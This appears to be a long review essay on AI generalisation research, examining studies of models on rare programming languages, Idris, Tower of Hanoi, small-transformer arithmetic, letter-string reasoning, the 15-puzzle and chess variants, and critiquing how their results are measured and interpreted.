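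They read the collapse as a failure to generalise beyond the training data. A few weeks later, a follow-up from the same group changed that picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the usual tools of a programmer. Each could edit files, run programs as often as it liked, keep its work from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the 80 problems under the different conditions:

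| Language | What a program looks like | Public projects tagged on GitHub | First attempt | Up to five repairs | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, read in four directions | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
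| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions without variables | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Python, for comparison | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |

The score of 0% in Whitespace shows that GPT-5.4 could not write a correct program without running it, or with only five repairs. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could learn to use the language.

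On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models mostly avoided writing the rare language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program to generate the code, ran the result, and corrected the Python if it failed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, first tried to add two numbers with a 1,884-character Brainfuck program it wrote directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test.

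Using a generator written in a familiar language resembles converting base-9 numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting back. The model can work in a familiar system, but it still has to know the unfamiliar rules to translate. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. For GPT-5.4, generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python, so the advantage came from having a familiar language to work in. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the models could succeed by writing and testing the code directly.

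Tools did not help every model this much. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 5% of the Brainfuck problems, and Kimi K2.5 solved at most 6.3% in any language except Whitespace. The six models were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages on the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Models with similar scores on familiar tasks can therefore differ widely on unfamiliar ones.

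The researchers also tried to teach the strategy to the weaker models. Written advice to use a generator hardly helped, but a small Python library of reusable parts, without any solutions, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 still scored near the bottom. For the two models that improved, the difficulty seems to have been building working components, since being told the strategy was not enough.

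### What the compiler told GPT-5

*Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026), a study from the University of Southern California, looked more closely at what feedback adds. It tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a serious but little-used language with about 2,300 public projects on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. The Idris compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run, is unusually strict and rejects any code that is inconsistent.

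GPT-5 solved 22 of the exercises at the first attempt. It had solved 45 of 50 matching exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, which is less common than Python but much more common than Idris. The researchers then tried several kinds of help on the unsolved exercises, each separately:

| Help | Total solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| Results of failed tests, one round | 27 (48%) |
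| Results of failed tests, five rounds | 27 (48%) |
| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 (54%) |
| The official Idris manual | 34 (61%) |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 (96%) |

The most common errors in the first attempts were names that did not exist in the program (123 cases) and names that could refer to more than one thing (111). Only 11 were type mismatches, even though Idris is unusual for its strict type system. GPT-5 apparently had a reasonable idea of how to solve many of the exercises but guessed wrongly about what functions were called, where to import functions from, and details of the syntax.

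A compiler error identifies the specific mistake in the program. The manual contains the same rules in general form, but the model has to find the right passage and recognise that it applies. Test results are even less useful at this stage, because the tests can't run until the program compiles. In the successful runs, most rounds were spent fixing compiler errors. Once a program compiled, it usually needed only a few more rounds to pass.

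Li and Krishnamachari did not test 20 rounds without showing GPT-5 the compiler errors, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the error messages from that of more attempts. But GPT-5 solved no more exercises with five rounds of test results than with one, which suggests that retrying alone would not have helped much. The 96% is also not comparable with the 90% in Python, where GPT-5 had a single attempt. Li and Krishnamachari acknowledge that solutions to the Idris exercises may have been in the training data.

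The study supports a narrower claim than the title of ITPro's *AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training*, which came from a remark by Krishnamachari. GPT-5 could combine what it already knew about programming with precise information about its mistakes, and this was enough for almost all of these exercises. Its parameters did not change, so it would begin a new conversation with the same gaps. The method also depends on immediate and correct feedback from something like a compiler, which few tasks outside programming and formal mathematics have.

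### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The test itself can also cause a low score on an unfamiliar task. The best-known dispute over this concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules stay the same as discs are added, so a model with a general method should in principle still be able to solve the puzzle.

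The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to write more. Accuracy still collapsed when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on general reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test had confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. The shortest solution for n discs has

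$$2^n - 1$$

moves. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At a rough 10 tokens per move, that is enough for 12 discs, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which take 8,191. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

That result avoids the output limit, but the models may be recalling a program, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks and web pages. The limit also cannot explain failures on smaller puzzles. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle in stages and found that they still had trouble at around eight discs.

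Even these failures do not prove that a model lacks the method. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With p = 0.999, this is 77% for eight discs and 36% for ten. The score falls steeply although the model is equally reliable at every move. A better measure would be the share of correct moves, or the position of the first mistake.

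Another of the puzzles, river crossing, contained an error. Pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's partner unless their own partner is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple study included these unsolvable cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as failures of reasoning. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

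### Controls for an altered test

It is hard to make the original and altered tasks equally difficult. The sums at the start of this section are not a fair comparison, because 27 + 62 needs no carrying in base 10 but two carries in base 9. A fairer comparison for the base-9 sum is 38 + 62 in base 10, which also needs two carries and gives 100. Wu and colleagues chose bases close to 10 partly for this reason, but they accept that no objective measure of difficulty may exist. The difference in difficulty between Python and Brainfuck is much larger. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores they report, because models now solve problems from mathematical olympiads. But an olympiad proof doesn't require thousands of symbols in exactly the right order, so this is weak evidence about Brainfuck.

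A human baseline would show how much harder the altered version is for people who know the normal one. Those people would need the same instructions, tools and number of attempts as the model. EsoLang-Bench has no such baseline, although one of its creators solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, the program that runs the code. Those problems can therefore be solved, but the creator could test each program while writing it, which the models could not do on their first attempts.

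A comprehension check should describe the new rule in the same words as the main test but ask a much easier question. In programming, the compiler provides part of this check. Every Whitespace program the models wrote on their first attempts failed before it could run, so those scores don't show whether the models had chosen the right algorithm.

A model's room to reason depends on how long its answer can be, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. With tools, GPT-5.4's score in the programming language Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%. A test without tools measures what a model can do unaided, while a test with them is closer to how programmers use it. Evaluators should run both if both matter, and report how many answers were cut off.

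Finally, someone has to check that every item has a correct answer. For puzzles and arithmetic, an ordinary program can do this before any model is tested, and it would have found the impossible river crossings.

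## Training small models on known data to see what they learn beyond it

When a model has learned from the web, nobody outside the company can say how new the rule in an altered task is. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on examples they have generated themselves. They then know everything the model has seen, so "outside the training data" has a definite meaning. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *It Ain't That Bad*, give this as their reason for not studying GPT-4 or Llama directly. To study spelling mistakes, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a model with 25 million parameters on simple stories without typos, so any misspelled word was new to it.

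These small models are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with the earlier ones and collects information from those that match. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps the network can carry out before it produces a token.

### Adding longer numbers

*It Ain’t That Bad* starts with a model that learned addition from 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers. Every number had the same width, with zeros in front, and the answer came out backwards, so the model saw 349 + 705 = 1054 as 00349, 00705, 450100. It got almost 100% of new three-digit sums right and 0% of longer ones. A second model, trained on multiplication, behaved the same way:

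| Problem | Same problem without the thousands digits | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,349 + 2,705 | 349 + 705 | 1,054 | 4,054 |
| 3,128 × 4,256 | 128 × 256 | 32,768 | 13,312,768 |

The model ignores the thousands digits of the numbers it receives. For all pairs of numbers below 10,000, its answer was

$$f(a, b) = (a \bmod 1000) + (b \bmod 1000)$$

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. The volume network continued in a straight line beyond its data, whereas this model repeats answers from inside its training range.

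In the training sums, the thousands position of both inputs always held a 0, so the correct answer never depended on it and the data contained no information about what a 1 there would mean. The volume network's training data had the same gap when shape was an input but every object was a box. The failure on sums may not be caused by length itself. In another version of the experiment, all the training sums had a 0 in the tens place, and the model again scored 100% on new sums of that kind and 0% on others, even though numbers with a different tens digit aren't any longer.

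### Which methods a transformer learns easily

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict when a transformer will succeed on longer inputs. They described methods in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can apply an operation to every token and look up earlier tokens that meet a condition. It can't contain loops, because the number of layers is fixed. It also can't do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input, because a method that works for 20 tokens may not work for 50.

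According to their conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training data is likely to succeed on longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer could do the task at every length.
- The method can be written as a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

Counting from 2 to 5 meets the conditions. The program looks up the last number written, adds one, and stops when it reaches the end number, and none of these steps depends on the length. Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on several such tasks:

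| Task | Short program known? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copy symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Find the most common symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a sequence made of two symbols | No | Failure at length 50 |
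| Decide whether the number of 1s is even | No | No better than guessing at five or more extra symbols |
| Add two numbers in the usual format | No | No better than guessing at five or more extra symbols |

Ordinary addition has no short program for two reasons. The model has to do arithmetic with positions to find the digits that belong in the same column. It also writes the answer from left to right, although carries run from right to left, so in 381 + 619 = 1000 the first digit of the answer depends on the last column.

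Changing the format removes both obstacles. With a letter in front of each digit, 54 + 37 becomes "a5 b4 + a3 b7", and the model can find matching digits by looking up the same letter. Writing the answer backwards, as "b1 a9", makes each digit depend only on its own column and the one before. In 381 + 619, for example, the middle column is 8 + 1 but its answer digit is 0, so 1 must have been carried into that column and 1 must be carried out of it.

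With the letters, models could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. But random sums rarely need long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues also tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain. Models that wrote the answer forwards failed on these, while most that wrote it backwards got them all right once the training sums went beyond 40 digits.

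The letters and the variety of lengths both seem to matter. The model in *It Ain't That Bad* also wrote its answers backwards, but it had no letters to look up and was trained only on sums of the same length. It scored 0% on longer sums. Zhou and colleagues found that even counting doesn't extend to longer sequences if all the training sequences are the same length.

Developers can also change the position coding, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer's input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites position coupling, a 2024 method that achieved strong generalisation in arithmetic by building the structure of the task into this coding. Like the logarithms in the volume example, such changes work because a person already knows the structure of the problem.

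The 2024 paper *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* changes the network so that it can repeat its layers more times on longer problems. The paper reports that the looped model did better on longer inputs than the methods it was compared with.

### How far to trust the RASP-L conjecture

The table of tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues classified a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it. Their predictions about changing a task are more convincing. Deciding whether the number of 1s is even requires a loop that keeps a running tally. If the model writes the tally down as it goes, each step becomes a separate prediction. Models trained this way on lengths up to 40 were all perfect at length 50. Zhou and colleagues also designed written steps for finding the most common symbol that look natural to people but need a longer program,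 and accuracy fell as predicted.

In another experiment, the model had to say whether 20 digits were all 1s. During training, any 0 was among the first 15 digits, but the model was also right every time when the 0 was among the last five. It could have learned to ignore those five, as the addition model ignored the thousands digits. In RASP-L, checking every digit for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out the last five would make the program longer. The training data favoured neither rule, so the success came from the network's design. A plain network without attention did not behave this way.

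Even if a short program exists, training may never find it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts that large transformers with random starting values will mix many computations chaotically, at least until one of those computations begins to improve the model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the program's length helps to predict the result, not that a trained model's parameters resemble the program. They also say that finding the shortest program for a dataset is probably infeasible, which makes it hard to know in advance whether training data are varied enough.

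### When the reasoning steps are new

Writing out a tally is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model produces intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this reasoning works on new problems. Their models transformed short strings of letters with two operations. "Replace" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Replace followed by shift turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The models had to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

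On familiar pairs of operations, the models got the whole chain right 100% of the time. On new pairs of familiar operations they scored 0.01%, and when one or both operations were new they scored 0%. Separate scores for the intermediate steps and the answer show what went wrong:

| Pairs seen in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
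| All except replace–replace | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–shift only | Shift–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–replace only | Replace–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model carried out the first operation correctly and then seems to have finished as it would for a pair seen in training. In the other two, it apparently wrote the steps in the order seen in training. The answer was still correct because replacing and shifting give the same result in either order. Anyone who checked only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had followed the instructions.

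Zhao and colleagues then changed the length of the problems. A model trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and it often added or removed letters to get back to four. A model trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed. In the format test, they inserted, deleted or replaced single tokens in the question. Inserting a meaningless token hurt performance most. Some of these changes affect more than the format, since deleting a letter changes the string the model has to transform.

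They support their view with a limit on the expected error under a new distribution Q:

$$R_Q(f) \leq \hat R_P(f) + 2B\,\Delta(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂_P is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error on one example, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The distance Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of examples under P and Q. If the test pairs never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The formula is therefore consistent with the models failing on new pairs, but it doesn't predict that they will.

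The paper calls chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, which is too general a conclusion from this evidence. Two operations form only four possible pairs, and the models saw at most three of them, so they had little reason to learn each operation separately. In the length tests, all the training strings had the same length, a restriction that had already prevented generalisation in the counting task. In the task with even and odd numbers of 1s, models could handle longer inputs because they wrote out the steps.

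The models failed on the missing pair at first, but quickly learned to handle it when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what the pair required.

### How variety can favour the general rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data to see when a transformer learns a rule that applies to any token. Each prompt contains a three-token example and the first two tokens of another. The tokens were arbitrary, but with words a prompt might be "cat dog cat, sun moon". The example follows the pattern ABA, so the next word is "sun". If the example were "cat dog dog", which follows ABB, the next word would be "moon".

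In the most biased training set, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. This allows a shortcut. If "cat" is always an A word, a model can identify the pattern as ABA from "cat" in third place, without comparing it with the other words. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the two halves' roles. The rule stayed the same, so this is a covariate shift, but a model using the shortcut would choose the wrong pattern.

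With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the biased model did almost perfectly on ordinary new prompts but failed when the roles were swapped. With 10,000 tokens, models succeeded on the swapped prompts at every level of bias, even when every token had appeared in only one role during training.

No training example contradicted the shortcut, even with the large vocabulary. A likely explanation is that the shortcut gets harder to learn as the vocabulary grows, because the model has to learn the role of each of 10,000 tokens. The general rule stays equally easy, since comparing the third token with the first two works for all of them. We would expect the same from RASP-L, because a program that lists every token's role is longer than one that makes a comparison.

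Varied training data can also help by including cases where a shortcut fails. Random sums rarely contain long carry chains, so a method that checks only the next few columns for carries is nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues therefore generated training sums with short and long carry chains in equal numbers. With this training, models that wrote their answers forwards also succeeded on the longest chains, where they had previously failed.

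Li and Webb also examined their models' internal activity to check that the general rule was responsible. They measured the average difference in activity between ABA and ABB prompts at the third token, then added it to the model's activity as it processed a prompt. If the model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to that of the other pattern. This happened in 0% of cases with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, in 5% with 100, and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. These results are from the point when accuracy first reached 95%. With small vocabularies, the share rose sharply if training continued well beyond that point, so a model can change its method long after its score has stopped improving.

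With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the share from 5% to 95%. But the ten patterns were also longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more of them.

Plain networks without attention gave similar results, though they needed about twice as many training steps. This suggests that variety in the training data mattered more than the transformer design in this task. The last five digits never varied in training, so a network could not learn from the data how to treat them. In the task of checking for 20 1s, by contrast, the design made the difference.

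### A puzzle model that fails on the easiest boards

In the 15-puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a transformer on solutions to a million random boards, generated by a conventional algorithm called the "teacher". Each training example listed the starting board, the tile that moved at each step, and a full stop at the end.

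The model played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two more by another route and failed on the other two. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also lost when the board was already solved and the correct output was just the full stop. In both cases it gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so a user could not have spotted them from its confidence.

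Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The expected number of such boards in a million training boards is about a third, so the model probably never started from one. The test of 3,000 boards had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one, so it was very unlikely to reveal the model's weakness on them. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the common, well-scrambled boards and fell steeply for easier ones, whereas people usually learn to solve the easier ones first.

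Nearly solved boards did occur implicitly in the training data, because every successful solution passes through one just before the end. But the model had to infer these boards from a long series of moves, since they were almost never written out at the start. The full stop also came only after many moves. The easy boards therefore differ from the training data in length as well as difficulty, like the three-letter strings on which Zhao and colleagues' models failed.

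### What carries over to large models

The models in these experiments know only letter strings or sliding tiles, so the results may not apply to a model trained on a large part of the web. Some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't remove the failures. *It Ain't That Bad* found the same error in addition at three model sizes, though all three were small. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their letter strings, with similar results throughout. But the markers for the two operations had no meaning outside the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore shows what the larger models learned from those data, which may differ from how they handle a problem explained in words.

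The mechanisms in small transformers at least partly match those in large language models. Earlier research had found components in large language models that represent a token's role in a pattern independently of the token itself. Li and Webb found the same kind of component in their small transformers, but their models then applied the pattern to the new words by a different method.

A model's size can also affect which solution it learns first. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb's standard 86-million-parameter model began with a method based on word statistics and switched to the general rule much later. A 0.5-million-parameter model went directly to the general rule, although it took longer to reach high accuracy. They suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical method. A larger model may therefore be more likely to start with a shortcut, at least when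 its data lack variety. Nobody has shown how size affects this in a model trained on web text and then fine-tuned.

The failure rates of small models are weak evidence of how often large ones fail. The addition model scored 0% on four-digit numbers because its training data contained none, whereas web training data contains many. Large models can also write out intermediate steps or use tools, as GPT-5.4 did in the rare programming languages.

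Suresh and colleagues followed one kind of change from a small model to larger ones. In their small model, typos activated additional internal features, meaning patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When every word contained a typo, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They then put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

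| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Llama also showed more active features as typos increased, so the small model's behaviour was a useful guide to what would happen in the larger one. But it could not have been used to predict the size of the drop, which ranged from about 5 to 16 points. Web text is full of typos, so they were not new to these three models, as they were to the small one.

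The drops are also suspiciously sudden. For GPT-4o mini, typos in the first 5% of words lowered its score by 7 points, but raising the share to 75% lowered it by only another 6. Some other difference between the original and altered questions may therefore have contributed. Repeating the procedure on the altered questions with the typos corrected would show how much of the drop the typos caused.

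## Testing chess models on unfamiliar positions and rule variants

Researchers can use chess to test both small models with known training data and large language models on the same kind of problem. A short program can check whether a move is legal, and chess engines, which play far better than any person, can grade its quality. Databases of past games show which positions are common. There are roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, so a few odd moves are usually enough to reach one that nobody has recorded. An evaluator can therefore vary how familiar a position is without knowing the model's training data.

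Obeying the rules and choosing good moves are separate abilities. Someone who has just learned how the pieces move can play legally on any board and still lose to almost everyone. Good strategy also depends heavily on the exact rules. Gu and Yuan's *EngineLab* held tournaments in seven chess variants between programs that weighted 11 strategic features differently. Six of these features helped in some games and hurt in others.

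### A third queen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from the website Lichess, each paired with the move that the engine Stockfish rated best. They started with about 528 million positions and removed 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. This happens only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and turns into another piece.

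The model never received the rules. It had to choose among 1,968 moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position, so a random choice would be legal less than 2% of the time. The table shows its results on sets of about 1,000 boards:

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with one of the removed combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
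| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model had learned how pieces move well enough to handle arrangements it had never seen. It could do this because its training data showed queens on all parts of the board, and only having more of them at once was new. The addition model, by contrast, had only seen a 0 in the thousands place.

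On the unfamiliar puzzles, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which must not leave its line because that would expose its own king to capture. The errors on the crowded boards must be simpler, because Black has only a king there, so White is never in check and has no pinned pieces. The model probably moved pieces onto squares that other white pieces already occupied.

The drop in move quality is harder to interpret, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position has. A puzzle usually has one, while a starting position has several that are about equally good. On the crowded boards, the model's move was among Stockfish's ten best 13.8% of the time. By a rough count, these boards have 60 to 70 legal moves, so a move picked at random would be among the ten best about as often.

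When the starting position was shuffled, the model often played its usual opening moves instead of adapting. It opened with d4 or c4, two-square pawn advances that are standard in normal chess, on 72% of these boards, while Stockfish chose one of those moves on only 28%.

### Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and her co-authors also had the model play whole games of two variants. Chess960 keeps the normal rules but shuffles the back row. Its starting positions include the setup with swapped knights and bishops that Wu and colleagues gave to language models. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

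| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournament games | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Score against five weakened engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players with a lower rating | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Lichess games against people rather than bots | 14% | 57% | 76% |

Even a 96% rate of legal moves is low for a whole game. If errors were independent, a player with that rate would make 40 legal moves in a row in only about one game in five.

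The paper stresses that in Horde the model did better as Black, where it had a new goal, than as White, and reports 76 wins in 250 games as Black. But its table of individual results shows 45 wins as Black and 31 as White, so 76 is the total for both colours. The difference could be chance, and Black has a slight advantage in Horde anyway.

The model's Lichess rating was no lower in Chess960 than in standard chess, but its score against engines fell by 25 points. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an engine searches for the best move in the same way from any position, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. When the back row is shuffled, people play worse too, so the model's rating against them does not fall.

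This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Most of the standard games were against bots, so they are little help in comparing the model with people at normal chess. Lichess also rates each variant separately, and the opponents in Chess960 were much stronger, with an average rating of 2041 compared with 1572 in standard chess. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, but the model scored 30%. Either its opponents varied widely in strength or its rating had not settled after 100 games.

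The engine tournament is better evidence, because the model played 500 games of each variant against the same engines. In Chess960, full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for both sides, so the model's lack of opening knowledge can't fully explain its weaker results. It must also have played the resulting positions less well.

The study's 2026 ICML conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, drops "compositionality" from the title. It still describes the model's rule-following as robust but calls its strategic reasoning more limited, which fits these results better.

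### Randomly placed pieces

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general language models on three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Positions after ten random moves by each side, none of them in the database. The boards still look much like ordinary games.
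- Random boards, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The table gives the share of illegal moves, with Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
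| Common | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Random boards | 51.6% | 72.0% | 65.0% | 12.4% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of a failure to generalise. The rules are the same on every board, so a player who knows them should need more time on a strange board but should not break them more often.

The random boards are less familiar than the others, but they also have the side to move in check far more often, on 54% of boards compared with 0.4% of the common positions. A player in check may make only moves that end the attack on the king, so a model that overlooks the attack can choose a move that would be legal without the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and on only 0.9% of those without one, or about 2 boards in 230. GPT-5 with reasoning therefore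 failed almost entirely because it mishandled check. The weaker settings had problems beyond check. On boards without a check, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% on random boards.

Some of the errors concern the answer format. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on the random boards. In these cases, Claude had begun to reason in plain text, although the prompt asked for a short structured answer. Excluding the cut-off answers, its share of illegal moves is 54.3%, close to Gemini's, though the remaining boards may be easier. The GPT-5 figures in the table also depend on notation, and use moves written as pairs of squares, such as e2e4. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's overall share of illegal moves was 29.7% in this notation and 33.8% in the usual chess notation.

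The text encoding may also add to the difficulty. It lists the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. To see that a rook attacks a king in the same column, a model has to count squares to find that column in each row, because the text for each row varies in length. This is similar to matching the digits in ordinary addition, which small transformers failed to do for longer numbers. Pleiss and his co-authors did not try other encodings.

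They had no human baseline either. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts looked for a certain kind of check. An unfamiliar notation slowed both groups down but left their error rates below 1%. That task was much simpler than finding a good move on a crowded board. A fair comparison would give people the same line of text and no board to look at.

### Does reasoning only amplify memory?

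To grade the moves, Pleiss and colleagues used centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Stockfish evaluates the position for the player before and after the move, and the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \min\big(\max(0,\; e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\big)$$

In one position, White was ahead by 338 centipawns. GPT-4o's move cost 31, a minor inaccuracy. GPT-3.5's move cost 713 and left White behind by 375. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as allowing checkmate. GPT-5's average losses were as follows:

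| Positions | All moves, minimal → moderate reasoning | Legal moves only, minimal → moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 56 → 9 | 26 → 9 |
| After random moves | 441 → 70 | 292 → 70 |
| Random boards | 838 → 287 | 537 → 186 |

On the random boards, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random legal moves, even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded its illegal moves. More reasoning helped a great deal, but the model still lost an average of 287 centipawns per move, equivalent to almost three pawns.

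Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning primarily amplifies memorization. Their main evidence is that the relative improvement per 1,000 tokens of reasoning fell from 22.5% on common positions to 7.2% after random moves and 3.8% on random boards.

This measure was almost certain to give this result, because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random board, and relative improvement cannot exceed 100%. Even perfect play on the random boards would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In centipawns, the gain per 1,000 tokens was larger on random boards (about 33) than on common positions (about 13). Pleiss and colleagues set absolute gains aside because the models had more room to improve on unfamiliar boards, which is a fair objection. But the relative gains for legal moves, before dividing by tokens, were 65%, 76% and 65%, with no overall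 decline as the positions became less familiar.

Reasoning more likely helped GPT-5 to work through rules it already knew than to retrieve remembered moves. With reasoning, its share of illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4% on boards that nobody has ever played, and to zero after random moves. If reasoning mainly helped with retrieval, it should have made little difference on such unfamiliar boards.

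The same problem affects their finding that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. The average loss on random boards fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the second figure is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was 66% below GPT-4o's.

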